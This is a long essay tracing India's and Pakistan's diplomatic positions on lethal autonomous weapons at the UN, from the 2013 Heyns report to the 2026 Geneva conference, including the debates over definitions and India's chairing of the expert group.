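# India and Pakistan on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations

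## The weapons, the UN forums and the two states

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which critics call killer robots, are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated them at the United Nations since 2013, mostly in Geneva, but have not agreed on any binding rules specific to them. India and Pakistan have disagreed for most of that time. Pakistan was among the first states to ask for a ban. India has resisted one, though an Indian diplomat chaired the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject in its first two years. India's votes in the General Assembly have since moved closer to Pakistan's.

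### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In a statement to the expert group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States delegation gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. Under the US military's definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular tank and fires, because a person chose the target. If the operator instead sends it to circle over an area until it finds a tank by itself, the same missile, with no change to its hardware, is an autonomous weapon.

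Most parties to the debate accept some version of the definition given above. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, noted that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch, which wants such weapons banned, endorsed nearly the same words. An ordinary armed drone has a human "in the loop", who decides on each strike, while a fully autonomous weapon leaves the human "out of the loop". The harder case is a weapon with a human "on the loop", who watches and can override the machine. Heyns doubted that the override would mean much in practice if the machine decides in nanoseconds, on data the supervisor can't see.

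The tank missile raises the separate question of whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by how soldiers use it. If the definition is based on use, an army can buy the missile freely and is accountable only for how it fires it, but if it is based on capability, any new rules cover the missile from the day it enters service. The wording therefore matters a good deal to states with advanced arsenals. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) listed the definition among the main disagreements still open in autumn 2025. In a working paper for the final round of talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states not to narrow the draft wording.

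The expert group adopted a "working characterization" in September 2026. Shortly beforehand, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that a weapon's capability determines whether it counts as a LAWS, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The group had considered proposals to go by a weapon's design purpose or primary function, but did not adopt them. The text treats an attack on a "specific group of targets" differently, but In den Bosch read that phrase narrowly, as a formation that the personnel themselves have identified. A weapon that is given only the category "tank" and selects which tanks to hit still counts. On this reading, the American missile seems to be a LAWS however its crew uses it on a given day. It is uncertain how firmly this reading will hold, because it rests on the chair's spoken explanation and the characterization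 leaves room for later revision.

### Geneva and New York

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

The General Assembly in New York, by contrast, adopts resolutions by majority vote. All 193 UN members can vote, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. But a resolution of this kind is a recommendation. Resolution 80/57, for instance, "calls upon" the members of the CCW to work towards finishing their text "with a view to future negotiations", but a member that declines to do so breaks no law.

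Geneva is the better place for a state that wants to slow new rules down, because its refusal there can block what the other 127 states accept. It can refuse on procedure as well as substance. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the members held their annual meeting in informal mode. In New York the same state can only vote no and be outvoted, and its vote is published. The Assembly can also adopt treaties, as well as make recommendations. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the Assembly had adopted it by vote. States that dislike such a treaty can stay out of it, but they can't stop the Assembly from adopting it.

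A preference for Geneva does not prove obstruction, though. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called discussion in other forums counterproductive. South Africa's delegate, whose country wants negotiations to start, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Singapore's delegate gave the best reason for patience with the CCW, which is that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons refused to join. The two camps disagree about whether the CCW should negotiate or go on deliberating.

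### What states could agree to

The most sweeping option is a full ban, under which no state could develop, make or use the circling missile. Its supporters at first wanted a pre-emptive ban, agreed before a weapon comes into general use. Time for that has been running out. Countries are already developing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A moratorium, or temporary halt, is milder. Some delegations asked for a moratorium on use until states conclude a treaty, according to a United Nations record of the 2024 talks.

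The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The tank missile might then stay lawful if its crew restricted it to military vehicles and set limits on where and for how long it could operate. The approach would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and perhaps those that target people. The Red Cross wants both kinds prohibited.

States could also put either sort of limit in a non-binding text, such as a political declaration. A government that ignored the limits would be breaking a promise but not the law.

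States could also leave the existing rules unchanged. Russia's delegate argued at the September meeting that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already applies in full to these weapons, and that the case for further restrictions is unconvincing. He added that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. His argument has some merit, because an attacker who launches one of these weapons must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. The usual reply is that those duties fall on people, and Heyns doubted that anyone could devise an adequate system of legal accountability for a killing that a machine had decided on.

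How strict a rule is and whether it is legally binding are separate matters, and states combine them in odd ways. Switzerland wants a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, but would accept a package with some non-binding parts. Türkiye joined the consensus in September 2026 on a text with several paragraphs built around the word "must", but its delegate first stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a treaty.

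### From the Heyns report to the November 2026 conference

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, raised the subject at the Human Rights Council in 2013. He feared that autonomous weapons might never be able to comply with the law of war, and he thought machines should not hold the power of life and death over people in any case. He also set out the opposing view, that such weapons might make war more humane and that rejecting them outright could lead to more deaths.

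Heyns argued that states should act early, even though nobody knows enough about a weapon to regulate it well before it exists, because the interests behind it may be too strong once it does. He pointed out that armies first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then armed them when that offered an advantage. He asked states to adopt national moratoria on aspects of the technology while a high-level panel worked out an international policy. Pakistan called for a ban in the Council's debate on the report.

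The subject soon moved from the Human Rights Council to the CCW, whose members took it up before the end of 2013. Informal meetings of experts followed, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group of Governmental Experts replaced those meetings in 2017, with India in the chair. The Council can decide by majority vote, but in the CCW every later step needed the consent of the states with the most to lose.

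In 2023 the CCW members asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty. The group worked on this for 30 days of formal sessions over three years. On the last evening, Friday 4 September 2026, In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The delegates adopted the text in the early hours of Saturday.

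The final version contains the characterization of LAWS, an affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, restrictions on systems that cannot comply, and measures on risk and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the text dropped references to ethics, to the design and development of the weapons, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that Russia and the United States also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

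That last cut concerns the central issue, and it makes it hard to see the text as a substantive victory for the states that want strict rules. The Red Cross told the preparatory meeting that the text mostly recalls general principles and lacks the operational guidance that people who build and use the weapons need. The agreed characterization is more valuable, because states had been unable for a decade to agree on what they were discussing. Even delegations that disliked the cuts, including Austria's and Brazil's, thought the result was a sufficient basis for negotiating.

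The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for the Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide whether to negotiate. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had backed negotiations by September, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership. Reuters said in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a November report carried by The News International, that around 100 states favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents.

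Successive drafts show how the need for consensus weakened that majority's position. Løvold (2026) followed them through the final days in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The first proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this was a "framework protocol", a term that apparently nobody in the room could explain, and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of the account comes from corridor talk. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, confirmed the central point in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026),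 saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and the members settled on "elaborate".

So the members agreed to develop an international instrument over the next two years, again by consensus, and left open whether it will be legally binding. Thoeni expects the work to determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation, which would in substance be a two-tier result. The Associated Press, in NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), described the outcome as a softened agreement to extend discussions, which seems fair. Any member can still stop the instrument from becoming a treaty at the end of the two years.

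### Two nuclear-armed neighbours

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and both hold nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that in January 2025 India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170. Their conventional forces are much less evenly matched. SIPRI put India's military spending in 2024 at $86.1 billion, more than eight times Pakistan's $10.2 billion. But India also has to plan for China, with which it has a disputed border and whose spending SIPRI estimated at $314 billion. If India accepted a limit on autonomous weapons, the limit would apply on both borders.

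In May 2025, India and Pakistan used drones against each other on a scale new to their conflicts. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir that April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck targets across the border. Four days of fighting followed before a ceasefire. India accused Pakistan of sending 300 to 400 drones in a single night, and Pakistan said it had shot down Israeli-made Harops launched by India. The Harop is a loitering munition, which circles over an area before diving onto a target, much like the missile in the American example. The September characterization excludes drones that a pilot steers throughout or that can only fly to coordinates fixed before launch, but it may cover a loitering munition that can choose the target itself.

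## Pakistan's call for a ban and its reasons

### The Human Rights Council debate of May 2013

Pakistan spoke twice through the diplomat Mariam Aftab in the debate on the Heyns report on 30 May 2013. She first spoke for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a bloc of 56 states, and asked Heyns whether national moratoria would be enough or whether states should start an international process towards a ban. Later, speaking for Pakistan alone, she said there was "a need to move beyond national moratoria" and that states "should consider a ban on the use" of the weapons. Her words come from *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013), a transcript and commentary for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that wants a ban.

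Aftab's request was fairly modest. She asked states to consider banning only the use of these weapons, whereas the moratoria Heyns proposed would also have covered testing and production. Her model was the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind people. Yet she also wanted restrictions "at the earliest possible stage" of development, citing drones as evidence that governments can hardly ever restrict a weapon once it is in service. The two requests are not quite consistent, since a state could accept a ban on use and still build and stockpile the weapon.

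Pakistan is often described as the first state to call for a ban, and this is accurate for the UN. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) describes the May session as the first time nations debated these weapons, and lists only Pakistan as supporting a ban. Cuba and Sierra Leone backed a moratorium, and Britain openly opposed both measures. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), from a British member of the same coalition, says Pakistan wanted a "pre-emptive ban treaty", which is rather firmer than what Aftab said. Campaigners wrote all of these accounts and had reason to be generous to an ally, but the transcript supports their main point. Non-governmental groups had called for a ban before the session, and the campaign had launched in April. India took part in the same debate but did not mention the weapons.

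That autumn Pakistan's wording in the First Committee became softer but extended beyond use to production. On 16 October its delegation asked for drones and lethal robots to be "checked and brought under international regulation", and suggested the CCW as one possible forum, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013). On 29 October it called for an international regime to curtail production "forthwith". Neither passage contains the word "ban". The CCW's members agreed by consensus in November to take up the subject, so Pakistan, as a member, must at least have gone along with the decision.

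### The case for a pre-emptive ban

Pakistan made the full demand a year later, in October 2014, when Zamir Akram, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told the First Committee that autonomous weapons would be "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable as well as destabilizing". He said states should therefore ban their further development and use in advance, and any state already developing them should stop producing and using them at once. Aaj News' *Pakistan calls for ban on autonomous weapons* (2014) gives the fullest account of the speech. In October 2016 Pakistan repeated this position almost word for word and gave more of its reasoning in *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, published by its mission to the UN in Geneva.

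Pakistan's claim that lethal autonomous weapons are illegal depends on its delegates' 2016 prediction that the weapons "will not be able to comply" with humanitarian and human rights law. That prediction is hard to defend for every such weapon. The American delegate had told the 2013 debate that US Aegis warships and Patriot batteries had for decades been able to run in a supervised autonomous mode against incoming missiles. Few civilians are at risk when a ship shoots down a missile over open sea. Britain thought existing law was sufficient to regulate such systems. Pakistan's claim also weakens its case for a ban, which would add little if every autonomous weapon were already illegal. Its best answer is probably Aftab's laser precedent. Governments are lenient when they judge weapons they have paid for, and states wrote a specific rule against blinding lasers instead of leaving each government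 to judge its own weapon.

Pakistan's ethical argument is that nobody should hand decisions over life and death to a machine. The strongest reply is that if a machine kills fewer bystanders than a frightened young soldier would, refusing to use it means more deaths. This doesn't refute Pakistan's objection, which never depended on the machine being inaccurate, but anyone who holds the objection has to accept those extra deaths. Aftab also made a weaker ethical argument. She said that when a side bears only economic costs and exposes none of its combatants to danger, it is no longer at war but engaged in "one-sided killing". But armies have tried to strike from a safe distance for as long as they have had the means, and the law of war doesn't require an attacker to be in danger. Her argument applies equally to cruise missiles and piloted drones.

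Pakistan's argument about accountability is stronger. The usual reply is that states and their leaders remain responsible. Switzerland told the 2013 debate that states may in no circumstances delegate their responsibility for lethal force, and France stressed the full responsibility of military and political leaders. That more or less settles who pays compensation, but not who goes to prison. Suppose a commander sends the tank-hunting missile over an area where he reasonably expects to find only tanks, and it hits a school bus. He and the engineer who trained the software may both be innocent of any crime. Still, this gap supports a total ban only if nothing milder would close it. A rule that made a named officer answerable for each launch, with limits on area and duration, might close much of it.

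Pakistan's last charge is that the weapons are destabilising. Aftab argued that governments will start wars more often if fewer of their own soldiers die in them. The 2016 text also says that the weapons would lower the threshold for going to war and would probably reach terrorists. In October 2013 Pakistan had already warned the states ahead in the technology that they could not assume others would never acquire it, and that they too would become vulnerable.

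Unmanned weapons can also make restraint easier, because losing one kills no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike partly because the drone had carried no crew. A leader who has lost a pilot would find it harder to hold back. Unmanned weapons may therefore make a first attack more likely but escalation less likely, and there are too few cases to tell which effect is larger. India and Pakistan's drone exchanges in May 2025 don't settle the question, since the two sides used drones freely but stopped within four days. A treaty would not bind terrorists, but it could keep state factories from making weapons that terrorists might steal or buy. That is a real benefit, though a smaller one now that so many of the parts are sold commercially.

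Akram addressed his proposed moratorium to "the states currently developing such weapons". A state with no such programme would have given up nothing, while its better-equipped rivals would have had to stop work.

### Drones over Pakistan

When Pakistan's diplomats raised autonomous weapons in those years, they almost always raised armed drones too. The United States had been striking militants in Pakistan's border regions with drones since 2004. In the May 2013 debate, the International Association of Democratic Lawyers said the strikes had killed about 3,000 people in Pakistan, many of them civilians. Akram told the First Committee that the strikes violated Pakistan's sovereignty and amounted to extrajudicial killing. He objected particularly to "signature strikes", in which the attacker doesn't know who the targets are and fires because their behaviour matches a pattern.

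Signature strikes connect the two complaints most clearly. An operator who fires because a group of men moves like a militant convoy is applying something close to a rule, and a machine could apply the same rule without the operator. Aftab, following Heyns, said lethal robots would take the problems of drones to their extreme. Akram said reports of work on fully autonomous drones had made the issue more urgent.

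Britain's delegate objected to the comparison in 2013, with some reason. He pointed out that people choose the targets of a drone strike, so different considerations may apply. Much of Pakistan's complaint also had nothing to do with autonomy, because a strike on a state's territory without its consent violates its sovereignty whether a pilot, a remote operator or a computer picks the target. It was also unclear whether Pakistan had consented. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president until 2008, told CNN in April 2013 that his government had approved a few of the American strikes.

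Even so, the drone campaign makes Pakistan's humanitarian case more credible. Few governments in the 2013 debate could say that a foreign power was killing people on their territory by remote control. The campaign also explains why Pakistan wanted to act early. Pakistan said it had watched a new weapon become routine before any rules existed.

Pakistan was meanwhile building its own armed drones. In September 2015 its army announced that Burraq, the country's first home-built armed drone, had killed three militants in North Waziristan, near the Afghan border. In October 2016 its diplomats again asked the First Committee to bring armed drones under international control. The strike was on Pakistani soil, so it did not contradict Pakistan's argument about sovereignty. It is harder to reconcile with the argument about due process, because the men Burraq killed had no trial, just like those the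 Americans killed.

Pakistan has since bought armed drones from China and Türkiye, and its air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. People steer these drones and choose their targets, and the centre does research, so neither proves that Pakistan is building the weapons it wants to prohibit. But Pakistan now has more to lose from a broad ban than it did in 2013.

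### From a total ban to prohibitions and regulations

A Pakistani diplomat, Tehmina Janjua, presided over the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, which set up the Group of Governmental Experts. Two months earlier, her government had called the conference "an excellent opportunity" to decide the next steps. The group's mandate fell well short of what Pakistan wanted, because it covered only discussion of the weapons and not negotiation of a ban. A CCW president can broker a text but can't overrule an objection. Her role shows that Pakistan was willing to work through a slow process, and the other members evidently trusted one of the most committed supporters of a ban to run the meeting.

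By 2021 Pakistan was asking the next review conference for a "robust, forward looking and comprehensive process". By October 2023 it had gone further: *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, from its mission to the UN in Geneva, demands a new CCW protocol that would "clearly spell out prohibitions and regulations". The statement also draws attention to a proposal Pakistan had submitted in the CCW for an "International Legal Instrument" on LAWS.

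A protocol with both prohibitions and regulations has a two-tier structure, whatever its sponsors call it. Akram's 2014 proposal would have banned the tank-hunting missile from the design stage onwards, while the 2023 proposal might allow it.

How much Pakistan has conceded depends on which weapons each tier covers. A two-tier treaty can still ban all LAWS. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Cuba's delegate wanted a treaty that would ban LAWS and regulate semi-autonomous weapons. Pakistan has not dropped the older language either. Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems* reports an appeal to a "handful of states" to stop opposing negotiations on a binding instrument "aimed at prohibiting" LAWS.

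On balance, Pakistan now seems to accept the two-tier approach while hoping for a wide first tier. This fits its conduct in 2026, when it did not block either of two texts that needed its consent, though it could have rejected them as too weak. The first was the expert group's September text, which India's ambassador described as built around the two-tier approach. The second was the November agreement to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding.

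Pakistan's diplomats have also begun to talk less about killer robots and more about military AI in general. In October 2023 they told the First Committee, in the *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, that work on LAWS should stay in the CCW while other bodies took up military AI more broadly. Pakistan had already submitted a paper on military AI to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate 65-member negotiating body in Geneva. In April 2025 its ambassador in New York, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, warned another UN disarmament body that autonomous weapons could start new arms races, as Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan warns of consequences of military AI* (2025) reports. That September the defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that AI without human control could destabilise the global order, and that the UN Charter and international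 law must fully govern the military use of AI, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025).

Pakistan made its most specific requests on 25 November 2026, four days after the Geneva conference ended. Ambassador Syed Haider Shah told the Security Council that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control, and that no state should ever use AI to target nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders order or withhold a launch. He asked for restraint and confidence-building measures because AI leaves people less time to think in a crisis. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) does not report that he called for a ban on autonomous weapons, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, repeated his call for a treaty at the same meeting.

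### Humanitarian and strategic motives

No Pakistani official says in these statements that the purpose of a ban is to hold India back, but that is an obvious inference. India spends more than eight times as much as Pakistan on its armed forces, so Pakistan would expect to lose an arms race in autonomous weapons and would gain from a treaty that prevented one.

Pakistan's own words give the inference some support. The written version of Aftab's 2013 speech referred to developing countries "who may not have access to this technology", but Wareham noticed that she left the phrase out when she spoke. She still said that the weapons would hurt developing countries most because they had borne the brunt of recent wars, which is a humanitarian point. The omitted phrase concerns who would have the weapons. The omission is limited evidence, because she may have cut the phrase only to save time in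 a three-minute slot.

Akram stated the general principle more openly in October 2013, when he told the First Committee that no state should get absolute security by leaving others less secure. He also asked for rules on lethal robots in that speech. The Express Tribune's *General Assembly panel* (2013) reports that he was also defending Pakistan's refusal to negotiate a treaty against producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear warheads.

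Pakistan resists a ban on producing fissile material but seeks one on autonomous weapons. The two positions are consistent if its aim is to avoid falling further behind India. Pakistan objects that a halt in fissile production would lock in India's larger stock. A halt to autonomous weapons, if it came early enough, would leave neither side with a lead.

Humanitarian concern does not by itself lead Pakistan to support banning a weapon, though it may do so when Pakistan would give up little militarily. When Akram called for a ban on autonomous weapons in a 2014 speech, most states had joined or signed a 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but Pakistan had not. In the same speech, he praised the CCW as the ideal place to deal with cluster munitions because it reconciled humanitarian concerns with "the security imperatives of States". Opponents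 of a ban on autonomous weapons make much the same argument about those weapons.

Fear of a first strike is a more specific motive, and the official record comes closer to stating it. The *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on clusters 1-4 First Committee*, issued in 2021 by Pakistan's mission to the UN in Geneva, contains a complaint that the country's proposals for a conventional balance in South Asia were being deliberately stalled. It also says that the interaction between advanced conventional weapons and "strategic capabilities", meaning nuclear ones, was eroding stability in the region.

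That worry arises because Pakistan deters India partly by keeping enough nuclear weapons hidden or mobile that some would survive an attack. If swarms of autonomous weapons could find and destroy launchers, or cut the links between leaders and their forces, fewer nuclear weapons would survive. Pakistan's leaders might then feel they had to fire early in a crisis or lose the ability to fire at all. Knowing this, India's leaders would have a reason to strike first. Missiles can cross between the two countries in minutes, leaving little time to check whether an alarm was false. Shah's appeal to keep AI away from nuclear command systems addresses this danger, though he named no country.

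A ban on LAWS would remove only part of that danger. Software could also threaten Pakistan's deterrent by finding a launcher in satellite images and passing the coordinates to a human officer, who then orders an ordinary missile strike. Such software is not an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions under discussion. This is probably why Pakistan has taken up military AI as a separate subject, and why Shah asked for confidence-building measures, which India might accept more readily than a ban.

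Strategic interest may not fully explain Pakistan's position. Cheap autonomous drones might help the poorer side more than the richer one, by letting it replace expensive aircraft with large numbers of expendable machines. If Pakistan had considered only the military balance, it might have kept that option open. Its moral arguments are also widely shared. Mexico and Sierra Leone, which have no comparable rival, raised similar concerns about the right to life and accountability in 2013. After a decade of American strikes in their country, Pakistani officials had reason to believe these arguments, even though the arguments also suited Pakistan's interests.

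In 2023 Pakistan argued for a protocol inside the CCW, where any member, including India, can block it. This choice of forum is harder to explain on humanitarian grounds alone. If the aim were to establish a norm against these weapons as fast as possible, the natural route would be a treaty outside the CCW, like the one on cluster munitions. The News International reports that some observers and former military officers now want states to consider such a treaty, but in November 2026 Shah was still asking for forums with "universal participation". A treaty that India stayed out of would bind Pakistan but not India, so from Islamabad's point of view it could well be worse than no treaty.

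## India's position and its chairing of the expert group

### India's policy since 2013

India first spoke publicly about autonomous weapons on 30 October 2013, five months after Pakistan raised the idea of a ban. Its delegation told the First Committee that India remained committed to the CCW and that states needed to understand the weapons' humanitarian impact better. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded no Indian request for a ban, a moratorium or a treaty.

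Indian diplomats have since added detail to their position but have kept to the same forum, the CCW, which they argue balances military necessity against humanitarian aims. India's ambassador Anupam Ray argued more forcefully in March 2024. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) pointed out that armies were already using weapons with autonomous characteristics on an unprecedented scale, and said that any discussion of prohibitions had to take account of this to be credible. Supporters of a ban see the same fact as a reason to hurry. Ray's point makes more sense as a prediction about compliance, since a state is unlikely to give up a weapon that its enemies are already using.

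In the same speech, Ray said that India favours legally binding instruments in arms control "as a matter of principle", but that "much more work is required before meaningful negotiations can commence" on a treaty. In the meantime, India could support a "politically binding" instrument, one without legal force.

In Geneva, India has called a treaty premature without rejecting one in principle. It came closer to opposition in New York, where it voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, though that resolution did not open treaty negotiations. Some campaigners see little difference between calling a treaty premature and opposing it. Civilsdaily, an Indian exam-preparation site, reports that Lex International named India with the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents in 2026. Calling negotiations premature every year delays a treaty about as much as refusing them, so the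 distinction matters only if India would eventually agree that enough work had been done.

India's main test for that is agreement on definitions. Ray told the group in August 2024 that definitions must be its priority. At the CCW's annual meeting that November, India added that it did not want to prejudge the outcome of the talks, since the mandate left the legal form of that outcome open. India's *Statements during GGE LAWS March 2025* (2025) proposed defining a LAWS as a system able to "identify, select, and engage a target with lethal effect, without human intervention". Most definitions require only that the weapon select and attack a target. Adding "identify" would exclude a weapon whose operator had identified the target.

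India's May 2025 working paper, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the fullest account of its policy. India supports banning the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating how armies use the rest. This two-tier approach resembles Pakistan's 2023 proposal, but India's exclusions make it much narrower. India would regulate only weapons designed for use against humans, and would exempt all uncrewed vehicles and any weapon already in use with a human in or on the loop. Each state would apply the rules according to its own "national policies and requirements".

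These rules would probably not cover the tank-hunting missile, because its designers meant it to destroy vehicles, even though the crew would die with the tank. India argues that the ethical problem lies in letting machines decide whether people live or die. That is a coherent reason for stricter rules on weapons aimed at people, but a poor reason for having no new rules on other weapons. On the chair's reading, the September 2026 text does not include the exemption India wanted.

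India also reads human control loosely. In September 2025 it questioned the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the chair's draft, because the group had agreed to "human judgement" and "control" in separate years and had never linked them. India said the phrase should not imply continuous human involvement, and that decisions made during design, programming and mission planning should be able to satisfy it. By that reading, an officer who sets a missile's search area before launch has exercised control even if nobody can call the missile back. India was right that states would read the phrase in different ways, but its own reading leaves out most of what supporters of strict rules want the phrase to require.

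### Gill's chairmanship in 2017 and 2018

Amandeep Singh Gill, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, became the first chair of the expert group. In November 2017 the CCW's members kept him on for a second year "without prejudice to the principle of geographical rotation", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). That wording suggests that other regions expected their turn. Pakistan could have objected to an Indian chair, so it must at least have tolerated one. India was a plausible choice in one respect, since it had neither asked for a ban, as Pakistan had, nor openly opposed one, as Britain had.

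Gill used the first session, from 13 to 17 November 2017, mainly to teach delegates about the technology and to bring lawyers, soldiers, ethicists and entrepreneurs into the same discussion. The group also agreed that humanitarian law applied fully to these weapons and that the CCW was an appropriate framework for them. China's delegate had concerns about the reference to humanitarian law and was told that the group was dealing with lethal weapons in armed conflict, where that law plainly applies.

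The group met again from 9 to 13 April 2018. It spent two of the five days on the characteristics of LAWS and one on policy options, according to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). An argument over definitions could have stopped the work, so Gill ran what he called a "LEGO exercise", in which delegates collected possible attributes of an autonomous weapon without having to choose among them.

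Gill handled the debate over human control in a similar way. Many delegations wanted the group to endorse "meaningful human control", while others found the phrase too vague or suspected that it would create new legal duties. Gill's "sunrise slide" divided a weapon's life into stages, from political direction before development, through research, testing and deployment, to use and a review afterwards. Delegates could then discuss what people should decide at each stage without agreeing on a phrase. India later argued along the same lines that choices made at the design stage can count as control.

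The last session under Gill opened on 27 August 2018 with another expert panel. Knut Dörmann of the Red Cross argued that if a machine can start an attack by itself, nobody can be sure where, when or how it will strike, which creates a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law (ICT4Peace, 2018). Acheson (2018) wrote in *A simple premise* that it was "a bit late in the game for more expert panels", since the group was supposed to recommend what states should do the following year.

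The drafting took up the second half of the week. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme Acheson was writing for, lists draft conclusions dated 29, 30 and 31 August, and a further version dated 1 September, the day after the session was due to end. Gill put the points everyone accepted in the body of the report and moved the wider argument into an annex, a summary for which he alone took responsibility. A delegation that lost an argument could still have its view on record, so it had less reason to block the rest. The report also set out policy options without choosing one, ranging from a treaty, through a political declaration and practical measures, to no new legal measures.

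### The guiding principles

The agreed part of the 2018 report contains ten "possible guiding principles". Under the first, humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including any future LAWS. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes argued that this principle added nothing, because no state had claimed the opposite, and that it left out human rights law, which matters when weapons are used outside armed conflict. He was right that it settled no dispute within the group. But such agreement is not automatic at the UN, where a separate expert group on cyber conflict failed to reach consensus in 2017, chiefly over how international law applied there.

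The principle on human responsibility matters more. People must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and a companion principle requires a responsible chain of human command. These partly answer Pakistan's complaint that nobody would be accountable. Article 36 thought the affirmation useful but pointed out that a commander may still be formally accountable for a weapon without being reasonably responsible for what it does, because his superiors have authorised it to act with too much freedom. If the missile hits a school bus, the principles ensure that an officer is accountable, but they do not require that he could have foreseen or stopped the attack.

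Another principle restates the duty of states to review new weapons for legality "in accordance with States' obligations under international law". The duty comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that India, Pakistan and the United States have not ratified. The wording adds little for these three countries because it was drafted to avoid implying that the full duty binds every state.

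Some of the other principles come close to India's own policy, including that states should consider how the technology might help in "upholding compliance" with humanitarian law and that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. Moyes replied to the first that a commander can already comply with the law by not launching an attack. He found it implausible that a treaty would accidentally ban ordinary sensors and computers, and noted that the ban on blinding lasers had not harmed civilian laser research. He was more sympathetic to the worry that export restrictions might cut some countries off from technology with both civilian and military uses, which is a long-standing Indian concern.

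According to SIPRI, the group resumed from these ten principles in 2019 and added one on human-machine interaction. Under the added principle, this interaction "may take various forms" at different stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The CCW's members adopted all eleven principles that November. *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bhatt and Bharadwaj, 2024) credits Gill's chairmanship with all eleven, which is a little generous because he was no longer in the chair. India's 2025 working paper reuses the wording of the added principle almost exactly.

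The principles do not prohibit any weapon or require a person to control each attack, which are the provisions ban supporters most wanted. In August 2018 some delegations proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty guaranteeing human control over a weapon's critical functions, but this remained one of the listed options. Before the session, Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* had criticized the slow progress, given that states widely agreed on the need for some human control.

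Gill later conceded that principles might not be enough and that states would have to connect them to practice and accountability. He still defended starting with them, because on a complex and fast-changing subject states can build up agreements without first deciding whether to write a treaty. The 2026 elements build on the principles, but they took eight years to produce, and armies kept developing the weapons during that time.

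### How far the chairmanship reflects Indian policy

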